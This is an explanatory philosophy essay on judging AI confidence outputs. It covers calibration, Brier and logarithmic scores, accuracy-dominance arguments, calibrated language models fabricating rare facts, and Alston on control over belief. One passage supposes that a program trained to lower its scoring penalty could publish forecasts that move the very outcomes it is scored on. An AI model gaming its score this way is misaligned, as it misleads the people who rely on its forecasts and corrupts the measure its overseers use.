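# Whether AI confidence and belief-like outputs should be judged by accuracy and calibration or by the norms that apply to agents

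## What is being judged when an AI system states a confidence

AI systems often attach a degree of confidence to their answers. A medical program might put the chance that a patient has typhus at 75%, and a chatbot might say it is "fairly sure" of a date. People judge these confidences by whether the answer was true, by whether answers given with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time, or by whether the system was justified in being that confident. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, has standards of all these kinds for human believers. Philosophers disagree about which of them apply to AI systems.

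System A, a hypothetical question-answering program, answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and is right 60 times. One judgment we can make about this record is that a particular answer is false. This applies to 40 of the answers, and in each case it doesn't depend on how System A did on the other 99 questions.

Another verdict is that System A is defective as a source of confidence figures. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right, but only six in ten were. The match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers is called calibration. It is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer, and statisticians have formulas for scoring it. Bad luck does not plausibly explain a gap this wide. If each of 100 answers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the expected number of correct answers would be 90, with a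 standard deviation of three, so 60 is ten standard deviations too low.

The remaining verdict is that the system, its developer, or whoever put it to use is to blame for not doing better.

A program can be well calibrated and still often wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, it is calibrated when it states 60% confidence in each answer and overconfident when it states 90% for the same answers. Even a perfectly calibrated program gets about one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, so a single false answer at that confidence is weak evidence about the program's quality. Measuring accuracy and calibration also doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for an error.

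### Beliefs, credences and confidence outputs

What is being judged depends on some terms that writers on AI use loosely. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) adopt the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's general definition of belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. For example, someone who picks up an umbrella on the way out believes that it will rain. Ma and Valton hold that a state counts as a belief because of what it does in relation to inputs, behaviour and other states, whatever it is made of. They therefore apply the word to AI systems, but think they would lose little by using "belief-like states" instead.

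A belief-like state is an internal state that represents something as true and guides what the system does, whether or not it is a belief in the full sense. An example is the state in a self-driving car that registers an obstacle and makes the car brake. The weaker term is useful because, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, no theory of belief is universally accepted and ascribing beliefs to artificial agents remains controversial, even though many theories would allow it for some systems.

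A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is likely but far from certain. A confidence output is any number or phrase from an AI system that people interpret as its degree of confidence, such as the "90%" beside each of System A's answers.

Confidence outputs come in four kinds. Two researchers at Google, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate three of them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. (A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token.)

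- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is, and the model replies "75%".
- **Repeated sampling.** The user puts the same question 100 times and counts. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the figure is 95%.
- **Token probability.** The user asks for "True" or "False" and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the token "True".
- **Internal decoding.** Researchers train a separate small network, a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street mention this kind in a footnote and take it up when they ask whether such models have credences at all.

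Whether any of the four tracks a credence is a question for experiment, but a prior question is what we want them to do. An engineer who wants to warn users about shaky answers only needs a figure that is right often enough, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Keeling and Street reject the suggestion that this is all researchers want, because many of those researchers say they want *honest* systems, and a system that merely imitated a well-calibrated person would not be honest about its own state. The complaint that System A's figures are badly calibrated is therefore about its outputs and holds even if it has no credences, whereas the complaint that it misreports how sure it is makes sense only if it has some.

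The last term is "norm". Graham (2014), in *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms*, contrasts the scientist's use of the word, for what usually occurs, with the philosopher's, for what ought to occur. The philosopher's use is the relevant one here. For example, it is a norm that a clock should strike on the quarter hour, even in a town where every clock runs late.

### What a standard concerns and whom it addresses

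Every norm has a content, such as truth, calibration, support by the evidence, or careful conduct. Some norms also have an addressee, an agent who is supposed to comply and whom others can hold accountable for failing to.

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes prescriptions, which are commands or permissions that somebody issues, from other types of norm. The chapter *The Analysis of Norms* divides a prescription into six components. Its character (ought, may or must not), content and condition of application form the "norm-kernel", which prescriptions share with other types of norm. The other three, which are the authority who issues the prescription, the subject who receives it and the occasion for acting on it, seem to him specific to prescriptions. A traffic regulation has all six. In *On Norms In General*, von Wright observes that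 the law of the state aims to make people behave in a certain way, whereas the laws of logic supply a standard for judging whether people think correctly, so a proof can fail that standard without anyone having disobeyed an order.

The sentence "beliefs should be true" could express either sort of norm. In *Non-Modal Normativity and Norms of Belief*, Williamson states both versions and does the same for two rival standards, knowledge and evidence. The table lists his pairs and adds a last row extending the pattern to confidence outputs.

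| Content | As an instruction to an agent | As a test of a state or output |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Believe p only if p is true! | A belief in p is non-defective if and only if p is true. |
| Knowledge | Believe p only if you know p! | A belief in p is non-defective if and only if the believer knows p. |
| Evidence | Believe p only if you have good evidence for p! | A belief in p is non-defective if and only if the believer has good evidence for p. |
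| Calibration | State 90% only for the sort of answer you get right nine times in ten! | A large set of answers stated at 90% is non-defective if and only if about nine in ten are true. |

Williamson derives the right-hand versions from the left-hand ones, but the fruitful part, in his view, is sorting beliefs into defective and non-defective. He reasons that animals and very young children also have beliefs, which can be right or wrong, reasonable or unreasonable, though moralising about them would be out of place.

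An accuracy norm can therefore apply to agents, and a non-agential norm can require something other than accuracy. Accuracy is one thing a norm can require, whereas a norm is non-agential if a state, process or output can meet or fail it without anyone being responsible for the result. "Believe only what is true" is an accuracy norm for agents. The evidence test in the right-hand column is non-agential, and it doesn't require accuracy, since good evidence can support a falsehood. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes rules of this second kind for how AI systems should weigh sources and express confidence, intended to apply whether or not the systems have beliefs or are agents of any kind.

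A sentence's grammar does not reliably show which sort of norm it expresses. Chrisman (2008), in *Ought to Believe*, points out that a doctor can tell a patient "you ought to have lower blood pressure" in much the same sense as a repairman says that the clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Although the doctor's sentence has a person as its subject, it describes how something should be, which makes it an ought-to-be. An ought-to-do says what someone should do, and only this kind seems to presuppose that its subject has control. Chrisman classes "you ought to believe p" as an ought-to-be, which is one position in a long dispute about whether people control their beliefs well enough to be responsible for them.

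### A thermometer, an illusion, a delusion and an attorney

Some ordinary cases show how the verdicts divide. A kitchen thermometer that always reads three degrees high gives false readings and is a defective instrument. Nobody blames the thermometer, though somebody may blame the factory. (Calibrating a thermometer means bringing it into line with a reference instrument. No success rate comes into it, so the parallel with System A is loose at that point.)

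In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. The experience misrepresents the lines, so it is something close to false. It is harder to call the experience defective, because healthy eyes and brains produce it. Viewers can't be blamed for how the lines look, but they might be blamed if they measure the lines and still insist that one is longer.

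Delusions are usually false, but they can be true. A man with delusional jealousy may have a partner who is in fact unfaithful, yet his belief is still defective because of how it relates to the evidence. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), which discusses people who believe that chatbots are conscious, classes delusions as irrational because they rest on insufficient evidence or persist against counterevidence. It distinguishes them from insincere or manipulative claims about chatbot consciousness, and calls the people who make such claims epistemically blameworthy for corrupting what others can know. A person with a delusion has a defective belief but may not be culpable for it, since illness is commonly thought to excuse.

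When an attorney cites a case without checking it, *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) counts this as a breach of an epistemic norm and not just as a mistake. If the case turned out to exist and to say what the attorney claimed, the citation would be accurate, but the attorney would still have been careless.

System A's readings, like the thermometer's, can be checked against the facts and found to be far off. But System A also produces sentences, as the attorney does, which is probably why people so readily think "it ought to have known better". Scholars disagree about whether it resembles the attorney in any deeper way. On the related question of moral agency, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp and a sceptical one. The accommodating camp holds that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could in principle provide rationality and normative judgement.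 The sceptical camp holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Agency and Architectural Limits* is firmly sceptical, arguing that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all.

Other writers already apply norms to AI agents. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) examines the demand that an agent give up any belief it judges itself unjustified in holding. In its central example, an AI agent finishes an investigation, and a highly reliable evaluator then warns it that investigations of that kind are typically defective. The warning is misleading and identifies no mistake. The paper argues that forcing the agent to drop its conclusion can destroy real competence. The paper disputes this demand, but throughout it treats the AI agent as something that has beliefs, assesses them and can keep them against its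 own assessment.

### What has to be settled

Three questions decide whether the verdicts of falsity and defect can stand without the verdict of culpability.

Williamson's examples of animals and infants suggest that there can be fault without responsibility. One objection is that calling something a violation already criticizes it, and there must be someone to receive the criticism. Pascal Engel presents another option in *Epistemic responsibility without epistemic agency*. He argues that people can be responsible for their beliefs, in the sense of obeying norms that regulate them, without being epistemic agents.

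A clock should strike on the quarter hour because people made it to do so, but it is less obvious why a belief should be true. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that beliefs have any distinctive normativity. He accepts that some prescriptions about what to believe are valid, but thinks they all come from moral, personal or possibly aesthetic value. If he is right, System A's figures are bad only to the extent that something else of value depends on their being good. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Social Epistemic Normativity* (2020) that some claims about what a person may or must believe are true because of what we owe one another as social creatures. A norm with that source would be hard to extend to something that owes nobody anything.

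It is unclear whether the norm applies to the outputs of designed systems. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the current evidence inconclusive. The "90%" may therefore not express a credence, in which case a norm of belief would have nothing to apply to. Like a thermometer, System A does have makers with purposes, and those purposes could supply a standard for its outputs. But that standard may only describe what the makers wanted.

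The answers affect how people should test such systems. An engineer could fix System A's miscalibration by having it display 60% wherever it now displays 90%, but all forty wrong answers would remain. Whether anything else would still be wrong depends on which standards apply. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a perfectly calibrated model can still violate epistemic norms in how it communicates, because its confidence scores can match its success rate while its prose expresses no doubt. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument about medicine, law and science, where an error does harm beyond the wrong answer itself, and says evaluators should examine the reliability of the whole pipeline that delivers an answer. Neither argument obviously requires the system to be a responsible agent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic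 Agents* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, goes further and calls for "epistemically virtuous behaviors" alongside good calibration. If "virtuous" is meant literally, evaluators could not test for it with answers and outcomes alone, as they can for calibration, because the system would also have to be capable of virtue.

They also affect who is responsible when a figure does harm. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted armed robbery. Ma and Valton ask whether the score itself wronged Borden, regardless of what a judge did with it. One of them finds it very intuitive that it did, but the other does not if nobody ever acted on the score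 or disclosed it.

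## Accuracy and calibration as standards

Suppose the engineer makes System A display 60% instead of 90%, and call the result System B. B's figures are better calibrated than A's and closer to the truth on average. The engineer made both improvements knowing one number about A and nothing about any of the questions.

### Scoring a confidence figure

Let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)² over all answers, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The logarithmic score is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, or about 0.11 and 2.30 at the same confidence. The two scores differ most at the extremes, where a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 has a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

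To calculate expected calibration error, the evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. All three measures are standard in research on language models, according to a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

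The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should state the credence she actually holds. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If her credence is p and she states c, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what she states, and the term (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. With a credence of 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she states 0.6 and 0.33 if she states 0.9. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c) is also lowest when c = p.

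Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and Y, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1, and so would do best to claim certainty. Marking answers right or wrong, with no credit for doubt, similarly rewards guessing.

Writers often describe proper scoring rules as incentives. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), for example, introduces them as rules that lead experts to report their beliefs accurately. An incentive only works on something that responds to it, but a proper rule can also score a system that has no credences. If p stands for the share of right answers among those with confidence c, rather than for anyone's credence, the same formula gives the average penalty that the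 system actually incurs.

### Three systems with sixty right answers each

System C also gets 60 of the 100 questions right, but it varies its confidence. It states 0.9 on 50 questions, getting 45 right, and 0.3 on the other 50, getting 15 right. Its total Brier penalty is 4.5 on the first group and 10.5 on the second, an average of 0.15 per question. A's total penalty is 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 = 33, an average of 0.33, and B's is 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24, an average of 0.24.

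The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of right answers at each confidence level and the overall share, so it is high when the stated confidence levels separate easy questions from hard ones. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three systems.

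| System | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Expected calibration error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 on every question | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| B: 0.6 on every question | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C: 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.47 |

B is perfectly calibrated, but its 60% doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust. B is like a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day, an example that Kalai and Vempala (2023) use in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to show that calibration is only a minimal requirement. An engineer could show users only C's answers at 0.9, and about one in ten of those would be wrong. No threshold could filter B's answers this way because they all have the same confidence.

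B and C both have an expected calibration error of zero. If C stated 0.6 every time instead of varying its confidence, its calibration error would stay at zero, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.24. An evaluator who reports only calibration would therefore miss how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones, which is most of what makes them useful.

### Calibration belongs to a series of outputs

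A single answer can receive a Brier penalty, but calibration applies only across many answers. With one answer, the share that is right is either 0 or 1, so any confidence short of certainty would fail to match it. We can still criticize the system that produced a particular "90%" for being badly calibrated.

Calibration also depends on which answers the evaluator groups together. Suppose half of System B's questions are about history and half about medicine, and it gets 45 of the history questions and 15 of the medical ones right. Its calibration error is zero over the whole set but 0.30 on each subject, as bad as A's. A hospital that relied on the overall figure would trust B's medical answers twice as much as it should. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) consider the extreme case and argue that among the answers a system gets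 wrong, any confidence above zero is too high, however good its overall calibration.

Measured calibration error also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Suppose a system states 0.9 confidence on 50 questions and 0.3 on another 50, and gets 30 right in each set. If an evaluator puts all the answers in one group, the average confidence and the success rate are both 0.6, so the measured error is zero. If the evaluator separates the 0.9 answers from the 0.3 answers, the error is 0.30. Lin and colleagues note that, in practice, the number and width of the groups can change which of two methods scores better.

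For systems that carry out multi-step tasks, it also matters whether the evaluator scores steps or whole tasks. Lin and colleagues describe a program whose two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail otherwise. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.25 chance that the whole task succeeds, but the true chance is 0.5. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each figure is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

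So "B is well calibrated" is incomplete until we know on which questions. Someone has to choose the questions, and the right choice depends on what the figures are for. Calibration is therefore relative to people's purposes, but it still isn't a judgment about the system's conduct. Cooks and doctors likewise care about different ranges of temperatures, but this doesn't make a thermometer an agent.

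### Coherence and the accuracy-dominance argument

Confidence figures can also conflict with one another. Suppose the engineer turns each of B's answers into its denial and B attaches 0.6 to every denial too. Its record on the original hundred answers is still perfect, but its figures for an answer and its denial now add up to 1.2. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which require these two to add up to 1. Matta and colleagues treat coherence as a separate test for language models. Among their requirements are that confidences in rival answers sum to 1 and that no claim gets more confidence than something it entails. (A calibration test that included the denials would catch B, since exactly half of the 200 statements would be true. Ordinary tests don't include them.)

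The accuracy-dominance argument is meant to explain what is wrong with incoherence by appeal to accuracy alone. The philosopher James Joyce gave the original version in 1998, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it at length. In B's case, the pair of figures has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether the answer is right or wrong. Had B stated 0.5 for both the answer and its denial, the total would have been 0.50 in either case. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, so it "dominates" the incoherent one.

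If the credences that an answer is right and that it is wrong add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the total Brier penalty by e²/2, whether the answer is right or wrong. The general theorem covers any finite set of propositions and any continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate however things turn out, and no coherent set has such a rival. But coherent credences can still be very inaccurate, as when someone has a credence of 0.01 in a truth and 0.99 in its denial.

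The theorem depends on the choice of measure. If the penalty were plain distance, B's pair would receive a penalty of 1 in either case, and no other pair would receive a lower penalty in both. Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to insist on strict propriety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Joyce later argued that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Under an improper measure, a person with those credences would sometimes expect another set to do at least as well, and so could rationally abandon their own. Alan Hájek has criticized this reasoning and Pettigrew has defended it.

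Only one step of the accuracy argument involves an agent who chooses. The measure of accuracy compares numbers with facts, and the theorem is a result in geometry. The principle that connects them comes from decision theory and concerns a choice between options, which here are sets of credences. In one formulation, if one option dominates another and is not itself dominated, rationality requires an agent not to adopt the dominated option.

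In a version of this principle that involves no chooser, a set of credences is defective if some other set would have been more accurate whatever the facts. A water tank might have two gauges, one reading "60% full" and the other "60% empty". If both read 50%, the pair would be closer to the truth at every possible water level, by the same 0.02 as in B's case. We can call the pair faulty without supposing that either gauge had options.

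The version of the argument without a chooser may be easier to defend in one respect. Different proper measures of accuracy can favor different coherent alternatives to the same incoherent credences, and an alternative that is better on one measure may be worse on another. Critics infer that a person might reasonably keep her incoherent credences, since no alternative is clearly better. That seems a fair point about what she should do next, but it has less force against the claim that her credences are defective, because on each measure at least one alternative is better.

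Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a difficulty for both versions. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, so some coherent pair is more accurate however the coin lands. But on the Brier score, any pair that guarantees greater accuracy has a credence in heads other than 0.7, so you would have to give up a credence that fits the evidence. Joyce and Pettigrew have both defended the argument against this objection. The case at least suggests that accuracy and fit with the evidence are different standards, and that neither applies only to agents.

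### When the figure changes the facts

Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the credences themselves affect what is true. The Stanford entry describes a mind-reader who controls whether a proposition X is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its denial, he makes X true. For any other credences, he makes X false if your credence in X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The pair 0.8 and 0.1 is incoherent, but its inaccuracy is only 0.05, while every coherent pair has an inaccuracy of at least 0.5.

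Joyce and Pettigrew respond by limiting the argument to cases in which credences don't influence the facts. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein instead keep the dominance principle for credences but reject it for actions, on the grounds that beliefs are supposed to fit the world and actions are supposed to change it. Michael Caie and Selim Berker think the case counts against the whole argument. Konek and Levinstein's reply suits an account without choosers particularly well, because they deny that credences should be evaluated like actions.

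On her *Research* page, Jennifer Carr describes an argument that epistemic utility theory, the general theory behind these proofs, is not a decision theory because it doesn't evaluate options by their outcomes. She thinks its real use is to explain how accuracy is related to support by evidence. She also reports a proof that Bayesian credences are guaranteed to be the most accurate only when they are certain not to affect the facts. Public election forecasts don't meet that condition, because they may affect turnout.

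Proper scoring rules have the same limit. Suppose that publishing a confidence of c that a share price will rise makes the chance of a rise 0.1 + 0.8c. Only 0.5 remains correct once published, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Publishing 1 raises the chance to 0.9, so the forecast is too high, but its expected penalty is only 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in cases of this general kind, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the expert believes after making it. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to an accurate one if the forecast's influence is bounded, but this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of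 rules that do.

An expert who published a forecast of 1 in order to move the price would be manipulating the market, and we could blame her. But training a program to lower its penalties could favour the same forecast without the program intending anything, if its forecasts influenced the outcomes used to score it. The Brier score would correctly measure how far the forecast was from the outcome, but not whether the program had found out a truth or helped to make it true. Carr argues that only finding out truths has epistemic value.

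### Carr's objection from beliefs about one's own beliefs

Some facts depend on a person's beliefs even when no mind-reader or market responds to them, because the facts are about those beliefs. Carr's draft paper *Against the Truth Norm* uses such facts to argue against the claim that we ought to believe all and only truths. She sets aside the objection that human minds are too limited for this. She also treats the norm as an ought-to-be, a standard for what a person's beliefs should already be like, rather than a guide to action. We therefore can't answer her by pointing out that nobody has to follow the norm as an instruction.

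Suppose the number of coins in a jar is even, but you don't believe it is. A norm that you ought to believe every truth about the world as it is would require you to believe both that the number is even and that you don't believe it is. But believing the first would make the second false, so the norm would require you to have a false belief.

Carr also finds absurd results in the ideal of believing what you would believe if you knew everything. In the nearest world where you are omniscient, you know how to cure cancer. There, you correctly believe either that you are letting people die needlessly, because you keep the cure to yourself, or that you will spread a cure for cancer. Under this norm, you should now believe one or the other, although both are presumably false of you.

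A weaker norm requires only the most accurate credences possible. Suppose that p is true and that nobody has a credence in p above 0.5. If your own credence were above 0.5, the second fact would be false. So the most accurate credences compatible with both facts are 0.5 in p, 0 in its denial and 1 in the claim that nobody is above 0.5. These are incoherent, because the credences in p and its denial add up to only 0.5. Yet for an ordinary coin toss, the appropriate credences are 0.5 in both p and its denial, with certainty that nobody else is more confident.

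A similar problem arises for confidence outputs. Suppose we ask a system how likely it is to state a figure below 0.5 in answer to this very question, and it states c. If c is below 0.5, the proposition is true and the Brier penalty is (1 − c)², which is more than 0.25. If c is 0.5 or more, the proposition is false and the penalty is c², which is at least 0.25. The system can do no better than state 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25. If it has credences, it could be sure that it will state 0.5, and so have a perfectly accurate credence of 0 in the proposition even though its output is inaccurate. To create the same problem for the credence, we would have to ask about the credence itself.

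One reply is to restrict the accuracy norm to propositions that aren't about the believer's own beliefs. Carr accepts that this restriction is harmless in many fields, including the philosophy of science, and it would also be harmless in a test on capital cities. But she thinks it is arbitrary in a general theory of rational belief. Whether someone is generous or secretive depends partly on what they believe and whether they share it, so beliefs about oneself can't be cleanly separated from beliefs about everything else.

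Another reply is to apply the norm to each belief separately. You ought to believe that the number of coins is even, and you ought to believe that you don't believe it, but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe both. Carr objects that a norm like this can't describe an ideal set of beliefs or explain why beliefs should cohere. That limitation may be acceptable to someone marking answers one at a time, provided that the demand for coherence has another source. Weakening the norm to "don't believe falsehoods" is less attractive, because a person who believed nothing would comply perfectly.

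Carr herself offers the most useful reply for judging AI systems. She accepts that sets of credences can be ranked by closeness to the truth, but denies that this ranking implies that anyone ought to have the best ones. Her argument doesn't change the fact that 0.5 is the least inaccurate output in the self-referential question, or that its penalty is 0.25. It would be strange to call the system defective for that penalty, since no possible output does better. Accuracy can therefore serve as a measure without an "ought" attached, but inferring a defect from a poor score requires a further premise about what the system should have been able to do.

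### Why a calibrated language model fabricates rare facts

Developers train a language model to predict text before they adapt it to answer questions. A good predictor is calibrated in one sense: it gives each kind of statement roughly the probability it has in real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that is well calibrated in this sense will make things up at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors.

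"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Real text contains many such reports, and most of the true ones are missing from the training data. Suppose that a fifth of all lunch reports are true ones that the model has never encountered. If the model is well calibrated, about a fifth of the lunch reports it generates should be new. But it has no rule for identifying which new reports are true, and false ones that sound just as plausible vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

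Nobody can directly count the facts that are missing from a sample, but there is a standard way to estimate their share. If many of the facts in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Kalai and Vempala therefore use the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number n of training documents. Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

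fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of the lunch reports in the training set occur exactly once, a calibrated model would fabricate about half of the lunch reports it generates.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Its most important assumption is that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true, so each is equally likely to be true. The result doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules. It also doesn't explain most invented book references, since the titles of real books tend to appear many times in the training data. Kalai and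 Vempala also warn that their result doesn't make fabrication inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

Later work supports that warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that fabrications are inevitable only for models that have not gone beyond text prediction. It also explains why such models tend to be calibrated. If scaling the probabilities of a model's likelier responses up or down would improve its predictions, its training has not yet reached even a local optimum. A model that never errs must therefore be miscalibrated in this sense. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on this trade-off, in which deliberately added miscalibration concentrated probability on well-learned facts and reduced fabrication.

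Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent fabrication, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) trace the problem to a simpler property, a model's tendency to produce statements that were not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a calibrated model must have this tendency when many facts are missing from the data, and any model that has it will very probably fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem either. Kalai and Vempala needed an additional assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements to show this, but Das and Srivastava's proof doesn't need it. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid fabrication, since the framework treats everything in those data as true, but it would never produce anything new.

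In this theorem, calibration means that a model generates statements as often as they occur in real text, whereas for Systems A, B and C it means that stated confidence matches the rate of success. A model could meet both standards by inventing a statement about someone's lunch and giving it a confidence of 2%. The statement would be false, but the Brier penalty would be only 0.0004. Lin and colleagues therefore deny that the theorem makes calibration a bad goal, since a miscalibrated model may also fabricate, without giving any reliable sign of when it is doing so.

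## Whether believers are responsible for their beliefs

A credence can receive a poor Brier score even if nobody chose to hold it. But people usually judge one another's beliefs by more than accuracy. They say "you have no right to assume that" or "you shouldn't jump to conclusions", as if the believer had broken a rule she could have kept. In 1988 the American philosopher William Alston argued that this way of talking doesn't fit belief, because we don't control what we believe in the way we control what we do. Philosophers still debate the question largely in his terms.

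### Alston's argument from control

Alston's target was a theory of justification, the good standing that a belief has from the point of view of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. On this theory, which he called the deontological conception, a belief is justified if the believer may hold it and unjustified if she has a duty not to. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course on epistemic normativity, reconstructs his case against the theory. In outline it runs:

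1. If justification is a matter of duty, people have duties and permissions covering their beliefs in general.
2. People have duties and permissions only about things over which they have voluntary control.
3. People lack voluntary control over their beliefs, or at least over most of them.
4. So justification is not a matter of duty.

Step 2 is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Alston also applied to blame. He spent most of his effort on step 3, where he examined three grades of control.

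People have basic control over an action when they can just do it, as most people can just raise an arm. Alston thought it clear that nobody has this control over believing obvious falsehoods, and he inferred that nobody has it over believing obvious truths either. The handout objects that being unable to believe that the sky is green doesn't rule out being able to stop believing that it's blue. When a proposition is neither obviously true nor obviously false, Alston thought that most apparent choices to believe it are really choices to do something else, such as adopt a working assumption. A commander who "decides to believe" that a bridge is intact has probably done this, and can act on the assumption without being convinced.

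We have immediate control over things we can bring about right away by doing something else, as when we open a door by pushing it. The nearest equivalent for belief is looking again, searching for more evidence or thinking for longer. These make no difference to most of our beliefs about what we see or remember. They may well affect what we end up believing on an open question, such as whether the butler did it, but to control that belief we would have to search with the intention of coming to believe that he did. Alston thought people almost never do this.

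Long-range control over a belief would be like a dieter's control over weight. Someone who wants to acquire a belief can read only one side, keep company with believers or try hypnosis. Alston replied that such projects seldom succeed, so they give us influence over our beliefs but not control. In *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* he added that even reliable long-range control would support the wrong duty. It could justify requiring someone to take steps that would probably lead to the belief, but not requiring her to hold it at a particular moment.

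Alston's survey leaves open whether our lack of control is just a fact about human psychology. Bernard Williams had argued in 1973 that it is more than that. If I could believe at will, I would know that I could acquire a belief whether or not it was true. But I can't regard something as my belief, and so as true, while knowing that I acquired it regardless of its truth. So I could never knowingly have believed something at will, and Williams doubted that anyone could have an ability they could never knowingly use. The handout's test case is forgetting. I know that I can forget things, although I can never know, of a particular fact, that I have forgotten it and still don't remember it. Williams's defenders can answer that forgetting isn't an action, and that people normally know what they are doing when they act.

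A defender of duties could appeal to earlier conduct. Perhaps a belief is unjustified if the believer would not have held it had she done her duty beforehand, by checking her sources or learning to distrust gossip. Alston objected that this derivative kind of blame doesn't track whether a belief is well placed to be true. For example, a woman whose whole community trusts omens may have done everything anyone could ask of her and still believe on hopeless grounds. A student may skip a lecture she ought to attend, run into an expert in the corridor and come away with an excellent belief she would not have formed had she attended. According to the handout, this shows only that two conceptions of justification conflict, and the defender could give up the one tied to truth. That would be an odd choice for someone judging confidence figures, since the figures are there to help people get things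 right.

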